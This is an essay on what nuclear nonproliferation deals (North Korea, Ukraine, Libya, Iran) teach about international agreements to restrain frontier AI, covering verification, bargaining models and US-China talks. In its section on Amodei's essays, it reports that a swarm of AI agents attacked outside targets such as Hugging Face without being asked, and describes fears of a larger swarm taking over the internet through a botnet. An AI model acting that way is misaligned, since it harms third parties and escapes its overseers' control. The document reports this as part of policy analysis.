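# What nuclear nonproliferation deals teach about international agreements to restrain frontier AI

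## The nuclear deals and the AI restraint now being discussed

An inducement deal is an agreement where one party limits a dangerous capability and others give it benefits in return, such as fuel, money, relief from sanctions or promises about its security. Four states have made such deals over nuclear weapons since 1994: North Korea, Ukraine, Libya and Iran. All four accepted restraint, which here means giving up, or not building, a capability that a party could have. The United States, with various partners, was on the other side of each deal and kept its own nuclear weapons throughout.

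Governments and AI companies are now discussing restraint on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. No government has yet accepted a limit on its frontier AI in return for benefits. Governments negotiating such a deal would have to decide what to limit and how to check compliance, and give each side a reason to comply even when it might gain by breaking the deal. Negotiators in the four nuclear cases faced the same tasks.

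### The four cases

| Case | Parties and date | Limits accepted | Benefits promised | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea (Agreed Framework) | North Korea and the United States, October 1994 | A freeze, and later the dismantling, of its plutonium-producing reactors and reprocessing plant | Two power reactors, 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year, steps towards normal relations | Collapsed in 2002–03 after the US accused North Korea of secret uranium enrichment; North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |
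| Ukraine (Trilateral Statement and Budapest Memorandum) | Ukraine, Russia and the United States, January 1994; the same three and the United Kingdom, December 1994 | Transfer to Russia of about 1,900 strategic warheads left in Ukraine when the Soviet Union broke up | Reactor fuel, American money for dismantling, security assurances | The last warheads left in 1996; Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in 2022 |
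| Libya | Libya, the United States and the United Kingdom, December 2003 | An end to its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles | An end to US sanctions, diplomatic relations | Libya handed over its nuclear equipment in 2004; rebels with NATO air support overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 |
| Iran (Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action) | Iran with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, July 2015 | Caps on enrichment, uranium stocks and centrifuges; a redesigned reactor; wider inspections | The lifting of nuclear-related sanctions | The US withdrew in 2018; Iran exceeded the caps from 2019; UN sanctions returned in September 2025 |

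A security assurance, like the one Ukraine received, is a political promise to respect or support a state's security. It is weaker than a duty to defend that state.

### Two routes to a bomb

The hard part of making a nuclear weapon is getting the material, and either plutonium or highly enriched uranium will do.

Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so states make it in reactors. Uranium-238, the common form of uranium, absorbs neutrons inside the fuel and turns into plutonium-239. They then have to dissolve the spent fuel and separate out the plutonium chemically in a reprocessing plant. North Korea did this at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site.

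The uranium route needs no reactor. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction, and weapon designers want around 90%. Centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders linked by the hundreds or thousands, raise the share in stages by removing uranium-238. In a sample of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. Removing 800 atoms of uranium-238 raises the share to 7 in 200, or 3.5%, which is fuel for an ordinary power station. Removing another 165 raises it to 7 in 35, or 20%, and removing just 27 more raises it to 7 in 8, close to weapons grade. Most of the separating is therefore done by the time a state holds power-station fuel, which is why negotiators with Iran bargained over stocks of low-enriched uranium as well as centrifuges. Their measure was breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough material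 for one nuclear weapon once it decided to.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, monitors such material through safeguards: accounting, cameras, seals and inspections. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that a bomb could be made. If inspectors find a breach, the agency cannot punish the state itself, but its board can report the state to the UN Security Council.

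### Checking a civilian programme and checking a rival

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping to the limits. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), an essay written with James McKeon for the AI community, distinguishes two activities that writers on AI often treat as one when they borrow the word from nuclear policy.

IAEA safeguards check that a state's civilian nuclear programme is only civilian. Inspectors aim for timely detection of diversion, which means noticing missing material before a state can turn it into a weapon. Arms control verification, by contrast, applies between states that may openly possess the weapons being limited. The parties agree on limits and a protocol, and each then judges whether the other is complying. This kind of verification has no standard form. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American and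 Soviet inspectors lived beside each other's missile plants, while the monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty detects explosions entirely from a distance.

An AI agreement between the United States and China would not fit neatly on either side of this line. It would resemble the IAEA's work in that much of what inspectors would want to see is commercial, since companies run most of the data centres, mostly for civilian customers. But the parties would be rivals of comparable standing, and each would insist on checking the other. Under the Iran deal, inspectors visited Iranian centrifuge halls, but Iran did not inspect American ones in return. Proposing "an IAEA for AI" therefore settles only part of the design.

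Panda and McKeon also argue that domestic and international politics have obstructed nuclear verification more than a lack of instruments has, and they expect the same for AI.

### Chips, training runs and model weights

Frontier AI depends on specialised chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes. The chips supply compute, the processing power needed to train and run models. Because some chips are more powerful than others, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, with one Nvidia H100 chip as the unit.

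In a training run, thousands of chips in a data centre process huge quantities of text and other data to produce a model. After each batch, the software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs score better next time. A run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, measured in FLOP. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 of these a second at the precision common in training. If 10,000 H100s work for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of that speed, the run uses 10,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 8.64 million, or about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The leading developers now have much larger clusters.

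Training an AI model produces its weights, the numbers that make up the model. They fit on a few disks, and anyone who copies them has the model. A developer that hands over its weights may still hold an identical copy, whereas a state that ships plutonium abroad reduces its own stock by that amount.

Running a finished model for users, called inference, also takes chips, often the same ones used for training. A data centre may train a frontier model one week and run inference for customers the next, and the building looks the same from outside in both cases.

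### The developers' calls for pacing

Some of the pressure for restraint comes from the people who build these systems. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement signed in July 2026 by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI. The count had passed 1,200 by the end of the month (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*).

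The signers' reasoning starts from the companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. Progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results, yet no company or country wants to slow down while its competitors continue. In their statement, the signers asked for the option of slowing down, but they did not propose using it immediately or set any limits.

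Two months later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and argued that developers must slow down now, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to help build their successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside targets, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

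In the essay, Amodei replies to an old objection that a slowdown is pointless unless developers know what to do with the time. He concedes that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argues that researchers can learn much from current models, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

The plan has three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work among its staff with the same access as an employee, which Anthropic committed to on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. Leaders of other large AI companies joined the call within days (Gibson,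 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Pacing in this sense is much milder than a halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. It proposes that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while holding firm on export controls, which restrict the chips China may buy. The September essay had promised that coordinated pacing need not end the American lead. A Chinese negotiator may well see little to gain from a plan that preserves that lead and restricts China's access to chips.

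### Diplomacy between governments

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). President Xi Jinping was in Washington that week on a state visit. At the end of the visit, the two governments said that they would resume the dialogue in November and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The Associated Press judged that the summit brought no major breakthrough, in a report published by ABC News as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Nuclear nonproliferation also came up at the summit, where both governments said that Iran should honour its commitment not to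 develop nuclear weapons, according to the same report.

So far the incident channel is mostly an intention. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in a November speech as a direct line for either side to promptly warn the other of a serious incident. The governments had not said who would staff the line, which incidents would count or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria one side might mistake a technical accident for an attack. Beijing calls the talks an AI dialogue, while the White House uses the term "super intelligence" and maintains that the two leaders chose it together.

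Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". This goes beyond November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the wording is loose enough to cover a human who approves a list of a thousand targets at once as well as one who approves each strike. The account also comes from only one side, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report on the interview, mentions neither a written text nor any means of checking compliance.

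It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place as a separate meeting. The governments had still not announced a date for it two days before the leaders met, and the Reuters report contains no mention of a decision on the incident channel. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that chips remained in dispute. That same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Bessent said the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced AI chip China could buy under licence.

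Wider groups of governments have so far produced declarations and forums. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They recognised that frontier AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm and promised to cooperate on the risks, but they set no limits and created no way to verify compliance. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and the United Kingdom declined. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly decided to set up an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance.

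The United States and China, the two strongest AI powers, disagree about whether AI needs global rules. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance and regards talks with Washington as one path among others (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). For now, any bargain between them would therefore have to come from direct talks. Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

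## Working out whether both sides gain from a bargain

Inducement deals, in which a state gives up its weapons programme in exchange for concessions, can last even though the other side has no obvious reason to keep making concessions once the programme is gone. William Spaniel, a political scientist at the University of Pittsburgh, set out to prove the opposite. In 2009, after watching President Obama urge Iran to accept such a deal, Spaniel decided to write a paper showing that power politics would doom it. *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019) recounts how the mathematics showed instead that these deals can work, which raised the question of why any state builds nuclear weapons at all.

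### The price of restraint

In Spaniel's model, two states bargain repeatedly over disputed benefits, with no fixed end. One of them can pay to build nuclear weapons, which would let it demand a larger share. The chapter *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* describes three cases. The state does not build, and gets nothing in return, if its rival would credibly go to war to stop the programme or if building costs too much to be worthwhile. In the third case, where neither condition holds, the rival immediately offers concessions that match the value of the programme, and the state accepts.

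Neither side then gains by dropping out. A state that builds anyway pays for the weapons and loses the concessions. If the rival stops making concessions, the state starts building, and both lose the savings from avoiding the weapons.

An illustration with invented numbers, much simpler than Spaniel's model, shows how this works. A state receives b a year for restraint. If it builds instead, the payments stop, it spends c now, and from k years later it gains w a year from having the weapon. Later gains count for less, so each year of delay multiplies a gain by a discount factor d, which is below 1. With d = 0.9, an endless payment of b a year starting today is worth b + 0.9b + 0.81b and so on, which adds up to b/(1 − d), or 10b. The state holds back if

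b/(1 − d) ≥ d^k × w/(1 − d) − c

Suppose the weapon is worth 10 a year, takes three years to build and costs 20. Its benefits would be worth 100 if they began today, and the three-year wait cuts that to 72.9. Subtracting the cost leaves 52.9, so a payment of about 5.3 a year is enough to buy restraint.

The most the payer would offer depends on how much it would lose if the builder got the weapon. If the payer loses whatever the builder gains, it would lose 10 a year from the third year on. That loss is also worth 72.9 today, so the payer would pay up to about 7.3 a year to avoid it. Any annual payment between 5.3 and 7.3 leaves both sides better off, and that range comes entirely from the 20 saved by not building.

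This explains one of Spaniel's more surprising results. In a Stanford talk that shares the book's title, Spaniel (2016) argued that international efforts to make nuclear weapons more expensive often help both sides, including the state that might build them. If building were free in the illustration, there would be no savings to share and the range would shrink to a single point. Similarly, *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (Duck of Minerva, 2012), a blog post on an early version of the model, argues that when weapons are cheap, the potential builder has the bargaining power to demand so much that its rival loses interest in paying.

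The post also notes that Spaniel's early model leaves out secret building, which lets a state keep collecting payments while it builds. If nobody notices until the weapon is ready, the minimum payment in the illustration rises from 5.29 to 7.26, barely below the payer's maximum of 7.29. Inspections that catch cheating early therefore lower this minimum, and may determine whether a deal is possible.

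### The commitment problem

In the example so far, the state has kept its equipment and could start building a bomb at any time, which gives the payer a reason to keep paying. Payers usually want some of that equipment dismantled. Suppose the state dismantles enough that a bomb would now take eight years instead of three. Building is then worth only about 23 to the state (43 for the delayed benefits, minus 20), and 2.3 a year is enough to stop it from rebuilding. A payer that promised 5.3 a year can now cut the payment by more than half without provoking a restart. Even if the payer had to choose between paying in full and paying nothing, it would do better to pay nothing, because full payment costs 53 in today's terms, while the loss from facing an armed rival in eight years is 43.

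This is a commitment problem, in which a party cannot make its promise believable because it will later gain by breaking it. The payer may be sincere when it signs, but the other side can work out what the payer will want to do afterwards and may refuse to dismantle for that reason. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several routes to war to this problem, including bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power, as a weapons programme clearly does.

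Spaniel's explanation of why states build nuclear weapons starts with a state that expects to lose the ability to build them later. It expects its rival to stop making concessions at that point, so it builds while it can. The threat of a future war can have the same effect. In *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War*, a later chapter of the book, Spaniel considers a rival that cannot credibly attack today but will be able to in future. The state has a chance to build before then, and it can expect concessions to end once that chance is gone. Spaniel applies this to the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949. The United States was too exhausted after the Second World War to fight a preventive war, but Moscow had reason to fear one later.

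Spaniel's other explanation is uncertainty. If the side offering concessions does not know how close the state is to a bomb, it may offer too little, knowingly accepting some risk that the state will build one.

Payers also stop for reasons unrelated to the other side's weakness, such as a change of government. If the illustration includes a 25% chance each year that the payer stops for good, each further payment is worth 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675, of the one before, so the stream is worth about 3.1b instead of 10b. If the state could never restart its programme, it would need more than 17 a year to make restraint worthwhile, even though the weapon yields only 10 a year.

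The payment a state needs depends heavily on whether it can restart its program. A state that can still build in three years at the same cost is no worse off when the money stops than if it had started building today, so 5.3 a year is still enough even if the payer is unreliable. A state that dismantles first, and would then need eight years to build, has to ask for about 12 a year, which increases what the payer saves by walking away. Negotiators can reduce the state's exposure by trading in small steps, as they tried to do in the Agreed Framework.

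The illustration makes the option to restart look better than it is, however, because nobody in it can attack. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) describes how this option worked out for Iran, which had come close to being able to build a bomb but had not built one. Iran first treated its programme as leverage. As its security worsened in 2024, the programme became something Iran had to protect, and eventually the programme invited attack. If a state keeps its equipment in case the other side doesn't pay, that equipment may become a target.

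### Early deals and late deals

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, 2016) models a state whose nuclear programme advances partly by luck, and a rival that sees the state's efforts and progress only imperfectly. Without a deal, the rival watches and waits until a bomb seems imminent, then attacks. Because it can misjudge the state's progress, it may attack when no bomb is imminent or fail to attack before the state gets one.

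*Give Peace a (Second) Chance* (Bas and Coe, 2018) finds that a nonproliferation deal is possible only if costly conflict would occur without one. A deal is most likely either early, when the state's nuclear programme is rudimentary, or late, when its rival believes the programme is close to success, and is unlikely in between. A late deal has to be more generous and relies on the threat of immediate conflict if the state cheats, whereas an early deal relies on the threat of sanctions.

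The earlier illustration shows why the price rises as a state gets closer to a bomb. A state eight years away accepts 2.3 a year, but the same state three years away wants 5.3. If it expects a generous offer later, it turns down a modest one now and continues its programme. A government known for paying at the last minute will therefore find few states willing to accept early deals.

Bas and Coe's first finding is that a deal requires the prospect of conflict. Spaniel, however, finds that two states can reach a deal even if preventive war is never an option, because avoiding the cost of the weapons gives them enough to share. Part of the difference probably comes from what the rival can see. In Spaniel's basic model, the rival notices at once if a state starts building weapons. If a state can cheat unnoticed for a while, it needs a stronger incentive to comply, and the savings from avoiding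 war can help provide it.

Bas and Coe tested their predictions against past deals over nuclear programmes and found support for them. But there have been few such deals, and a scholar who knows how a programme ended may find it hard to judge how close to a bomb it looked at the time.

### The assurance dilemma

Governments that offer payment usually also threaten sanctions or force. In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, argues that a stronger threat is not necessarily more effective, because a threat works only if the target believes that compliance will spare it. He describes an assurance dilemma, in which the steps a government takes to make its threat believable also make the target less likely to believe that the government will hold back after the target complies.

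The target's incentive to comply should depend on how much compliance lowers its risk of attack. In another invented example, a state expects a 50% chance of attack if it refuses a demand and 10% if it complies, so complying reduces the risk by 40 percentage points. Its opponent then moves bombers into range and talks about regime change, and the state revises its estimates to 90% and 80%. The threat is now much more credible, but complying reduces the risk by only 10 points.

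In *When Do Threats Work*, the introduction to the 2025 book *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly gives three reasons why a state might be punished even after doing what was asked. The government making the threat often has several demands, and can keep punishing the target over those it hasn't met. Other governments may attack or impose sanctions independently. And by complying, the target may reveal past misdeeds that bring new threats. Pauly proposes a remedy for each problem. The threatening government should tie separate penalties to separate demands, show that it can control allies who might spoil the deal, and tell the target what it already knows about the target's programme.

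South Africa illustrates the first problem. In the 1970s and 1980s it faced pressure to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and to end apartheid. Its leaders concluded that giving way on the nuclear issue would bring no relief from sanctions, and they secretly built an arsenal. In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein's government destroyed its weapons programme and admitted inspectors, but disclosed only what it thought its opponents already knew. Its leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions, and Saddam told advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

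Pauly reads the 2015 Iran deal as a case where assurance worked. The Obama administration made clear that it was bargaining only over the nuclear programme, not Iran's missiles or foreign policy, and it separated the nuclear sanctions from the others. Israel was outside the talks and might have attacked no matter what Iran agreed to. On Pauly's account, Iran negotiated only after the Israeli threat had become less credible, the opposite of what a theory based on threats alone would predict.

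The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. By three counts, American threats have succeeded 18%, 29% or 31% of the time. These figures show that powerful states often fail, but they don't explain why. Pauly studies in depth four of at least 21 cases in which states used threats to enforce nonproliferation. Pauly acknowledges that one episode counts against the theory. In 2003, after the American invasion of Iraq, Iran scaled back its weapons work under severe military threat, although nobody had tried to reassure it. Pauly replies that the concession was partial and that Iran moved some of the work into more deniable forms. Threats alone therefore seem able to win some concessions, but perhaps not a lasting settlement.

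### Two rivals and no payment

The calculation is different when two comparable powers restrain each other and neither pays the other. Each side benefits from the other's restraint, and the penalty for cheating is a return to the race. The main question is how quickly cheating would be detected compared with how quickly it would benefit the cheater.

Another small illustration separates the two. Mutual restraint is worth r a year more to each side than racing. A cheater works in secret until it pulls ahead, and then gains g a year, again measured against racing, until its rival has noticed and caught up. After that both sides race. If the cheater stays ahead for m years, and the cost of cheating is small enough to ignore, restraint holds when

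r ≥ g × (1 − d^m)

If r = 3, g = 20 and d = 0.9, a one-year lead makes the right-hand side 2, so neither party cheats. A two-year lead makes it 3.8, and the agreement fails. If the rival can detect the cheating and respond before any lead appears, m is zero and cheating gains nothing, however large the prize. But a cheater might use its lead to lock in its advantage for good. No later penalty could deter it, so the cheating would have to be caught before then. Detection alone is not enough in either case, because m also includes the time the rival needs to catch up. A party that has shut down its factories and dispersed its engineers may spot cheating on the first day and still fall years behind.

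*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) gives a fuller treatment. In its main model, one state can arm and the other monitors it. Each attempt to arm has some chance of success and some chance of detection, and monitoring never produces a false alarm. The first state complies if the value of the deal, multiplied by the chance that cheating is detected, is at least the expected gain from arming minus the cost of arming. The faster the state can arm, and the more the new weapons would shift the balance of power, the better the monitoring has to be. An online appendix shows that the main results still hold when both sides can arm.

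### Transparency against security

Coe and Vaynman think that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why arms control is rare, cannot fully explain it, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. In their model, a workable deal always exists if inspections carry no military risk, even when cheating would quickly bring a decisive advantage. With good enough monitoring, a cheater sets off the same response it would have faced without a deal, so it gains nothing. Until someone cheats, both sides save the cost of the arms race.

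But inspections can reveal more than whether a state is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If no level of openness meets both requirements, the states cannot make a deal, even if both would prefer one.

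The tension between verifying a limit and protecting military secrets depends partly on what is being limited. Inspectors have to look harder for something small, quick to make and easy to mistake for civilian equipment. The tension also depends on what else they would see while looking. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They could not agree to limit aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Checking would have required inspectors, and Britain feared they would discover how depleted its military stocks were.

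Negotiators can sometimes ease the problem by designing inspections that reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept such visits to its own factories. Later in the decade it proposed intrusive inspection of a single production plant, using a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the plant was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The Soviet leadership also came to think that its generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. These changes led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

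Iraq is the most disputed of Coe and Vaynman's cases. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was backing attempts to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger to Saddam, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse full inspections, and the United States and Iraq would have avoided the 2003 war. Pauly's reading of the same period makes that hard to accept, because if Iraq's leaders believed that sanctions would continue whatever they did, they had a reason for defiance that safer inspections would not have removed.

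Coe and Vaynman also argue that domestic politics obstructs arms control only because inspections are dangerous, so governments refuse the intrusive checks that would satisfy hawks on the other side. Panda and McKeon, by contrast, treat politics as the larger obstacle in its own right. Better inspection instruments could make agreements that now look politically hopeless possible if Coe and Vaynman are right, but could work perfectly and still go unused if Panda and McKeon are.

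A neutral inspectorate might help by reporting only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and keep spies out, and that trust can fail, as it did when spies infiltrated the inspections in Iraq. Satellites and other remote sensors avoid this problem when they can detect enough from outside.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe a further dilemma with technologies that have civilian uses. States want to curb costly military competition without limiting valuable civilian uses. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could have taken the extreme step of banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have been easy to check but very expensive for everyone. A ban on all large AI data centres would also be easy to check, because such buildings are hard to hide, but it too would be very expensive for everyone.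 A limit on training alone would spare commercial use, but an inspector who gets close enough to tell training from commercial use may also be close enough to steal the model weights.

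## Deciding who would be restrained, and in return for what

An agreement to restrain frontier AI could bind very different parties. The United States and China could agree to limit each other, the leading AI powers could offer other states chips or access to models in return for accepting limits, or a government could restrain its own companies. A lesson from a nuclear deal may apply to one of these arrangements but mislead negotiators in another.

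### Three possible bargains

In a bargain between the United States and China, each would give up some capability or speed if the other did too, and neither would compensate the other. The closest nuclear precedents are the American-Soviet arms control treaties. Very few agreements of this kind exist for AI. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, takes the 2024 promise by Biden and Xi to keep nuclear launches under human control as evidence of a growing international consensus. But that promise required little sacrifice, because neither government had shown any wish to delegate the launch decision. A limit on training runs would require both to give up far more.

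The four nuclear deals mostly resemble a bargain with a recipient state, since in each one strong states offered a weaker state things it lacked. A country with money but few chips, or with good engineers but no frontier developer, might accept limits on similar terms. It could promise to cap the size of the models it trains, keep its chips away from third parties and admit inspectors.

Restraint on AI would probably require smaller concessions than the nuclear deals did. North Korea had a working reactor and Ukraine had warheads on its soil, whereas most states that want American chips are nowhere near building a frontier model. For the same reason, restraining these states would achieve little unless whoever offers the deal is mainly worried that they will host somebody else's training run.

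A government can restrain its own companies by law, but it may still choose to offer them something in return. In 1957 the US Congress capped nuclear plant operators' liability for accidents, because private firms would not build plants without that protection. The operators needed a licence and had to carry insurance. AI companies might want similar protection from lawsuits, or permission to coordinate with competitors.

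In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Domestic governance also affects what a government can offer abroad. Washington cannot credibly promise Beijing that American companies will stay under a limit if it has no legal means to enforce that limit, and the accord that Trump and six companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary.

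### Argentina and Brazil

The four deals offer little guidance on how two rivals can inspect each other, but Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other since the early 1990s. Both were under military rule for much of the 1970s and early 1980s, and both developed enrichment plants outside international safeguards. Argentina announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, and Brazil followed in 1987. Neither had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered discriminatory.

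The civilian presidents of Argentina and Brazil began by showing each other their nuclear facilities. In July 1987 Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina took José Sarney of Brazil to the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, and Sarney returned the invitation the next year. In July 1991 the two countries signed a treaty that limited both programmes to peaceful uses and created a joint inspectorate, known as ABACC. Each country's inspectors check the other's sites. The IAEA also inspects both countries, which guards against the neighbours covering for each other.

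Neither Argentina nor Brazil paid the other, and both kept their enrichment plants. Brazil also kept some details of its centrifuges secret by putting panels around them at its Resende plant. In 2004 it agreed with the IAEA on checks that let inspectors follow the uranium without fully seeing the centrifuges. If China and the United States inspected each other's data centres, they would need a similar arrangement to protect model weights.

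Argentina and Brazil had an easier problem than the United States and China do. Neither had a bomb, and in 1979 they had settled their main dispute, which was over dams on the Paraná river. Their new civilian governments also both wanted to rein in the military. The United States and China are already competing in the technology they would limit, and they could still go to war over Taiwan. Argentina and Brazil also took four years to get from the first presidential visit to the treaty, while Amodei's warning in September 2026 was about the next six to twelve months.

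### What the choice of four cases hides

South Korea and Taiwan also gave up nuclear weapons programmes, but neither signed a deal like North Korea's or Iran's. President Park Chung-hee of South Korea started secret weapons work in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew a division of its troops, and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials threatened to hold back financing for South Korea's power reactors and warned that the alliance was at risk. Park cancelled the purchase in January 1976.

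Taiwan promised in 1976, under American pressure, not to reprocess spent fuel. It later secretly resumed weapons-related work. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of its nuclear research institute, defected to the United States with evidence, and Washington made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor.

The four inducement deals are more useful for studying how a deal can break down than for estimating how often deals fail. Governments tend to write formal bargains with states that have resisted quieter pressure, so the four cases are drawn from the hardest ones. They also leave out states that stopped before anybody made them an offer. Taken alone, they may therefore make negotiated restraint look more likely to fail than it is.

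South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear weapons programmes under American pressure, partly because they depended on the United States for their defence. Allies that depend on the United States for both defence and chips might accept limits on AI without a formal deal. But relying on such pressure alone is risky, because Taiwan later resumed its programme and the United States got its proof from a defector.

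### Chips for the United Arab Emirates

The closest existing example of a working inducement deal in AI involves G42, an Abu Dhabi company chaired by the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). American officials feared its links with Huawei and other Chinese firms would give China access to American technology. In late 2023 G42 said it was phasing out Chinese hardware, and it later sold its stakes in Chinese companies. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, under a binding security agreement that the companies worked out in consultation with the American and UAE governments.

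The rewards then grew. In May 2025 the U.S. and UAE presidents unveiled a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described it as the largest such deployment outside the United States. That November the department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. In July 2026 it dropped the licence requirement for the UAE government and for approved companies, including G42. The department's reasons included the UAE's role in the war on Iran and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026).

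G42 can now buy advanced chips without limit, but it must become an American company within nine months, according to Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*. Work on the campus lags behind the permissions. In late October, its first 200 megawatts were still due to start operating in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

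Access to chips clearly motivated G42, which gave up suppliers and investments before most of the chips arrived. But the limit it accepted was on its partners. No publicly known term stops the UAE from training a model as large as its chips allow, and the chips provided in return increase the capability that an AI restraint agreement would limit. Critics cited by Mattone also fear that the computing power could end up rented to China.

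### Chip sales to China

China promised no restraint on AI in return for being sold Nvidia chips, although the sales can resemble an inducement. The first case was the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to meet American export limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal on rare-earth magnets. Nvidia then agreed to give the US government 15% of the proceeds, but Fortune (2025) reported in late August that the government had still not published a regulation codifying the arrangement.

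Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20 chips that quarter if the two governments resolved their differences. It sold about $50 million worth, according to VectorShift's summary of the next earnings call, which attributes the shortfall to geopolitics and Chinese competition.

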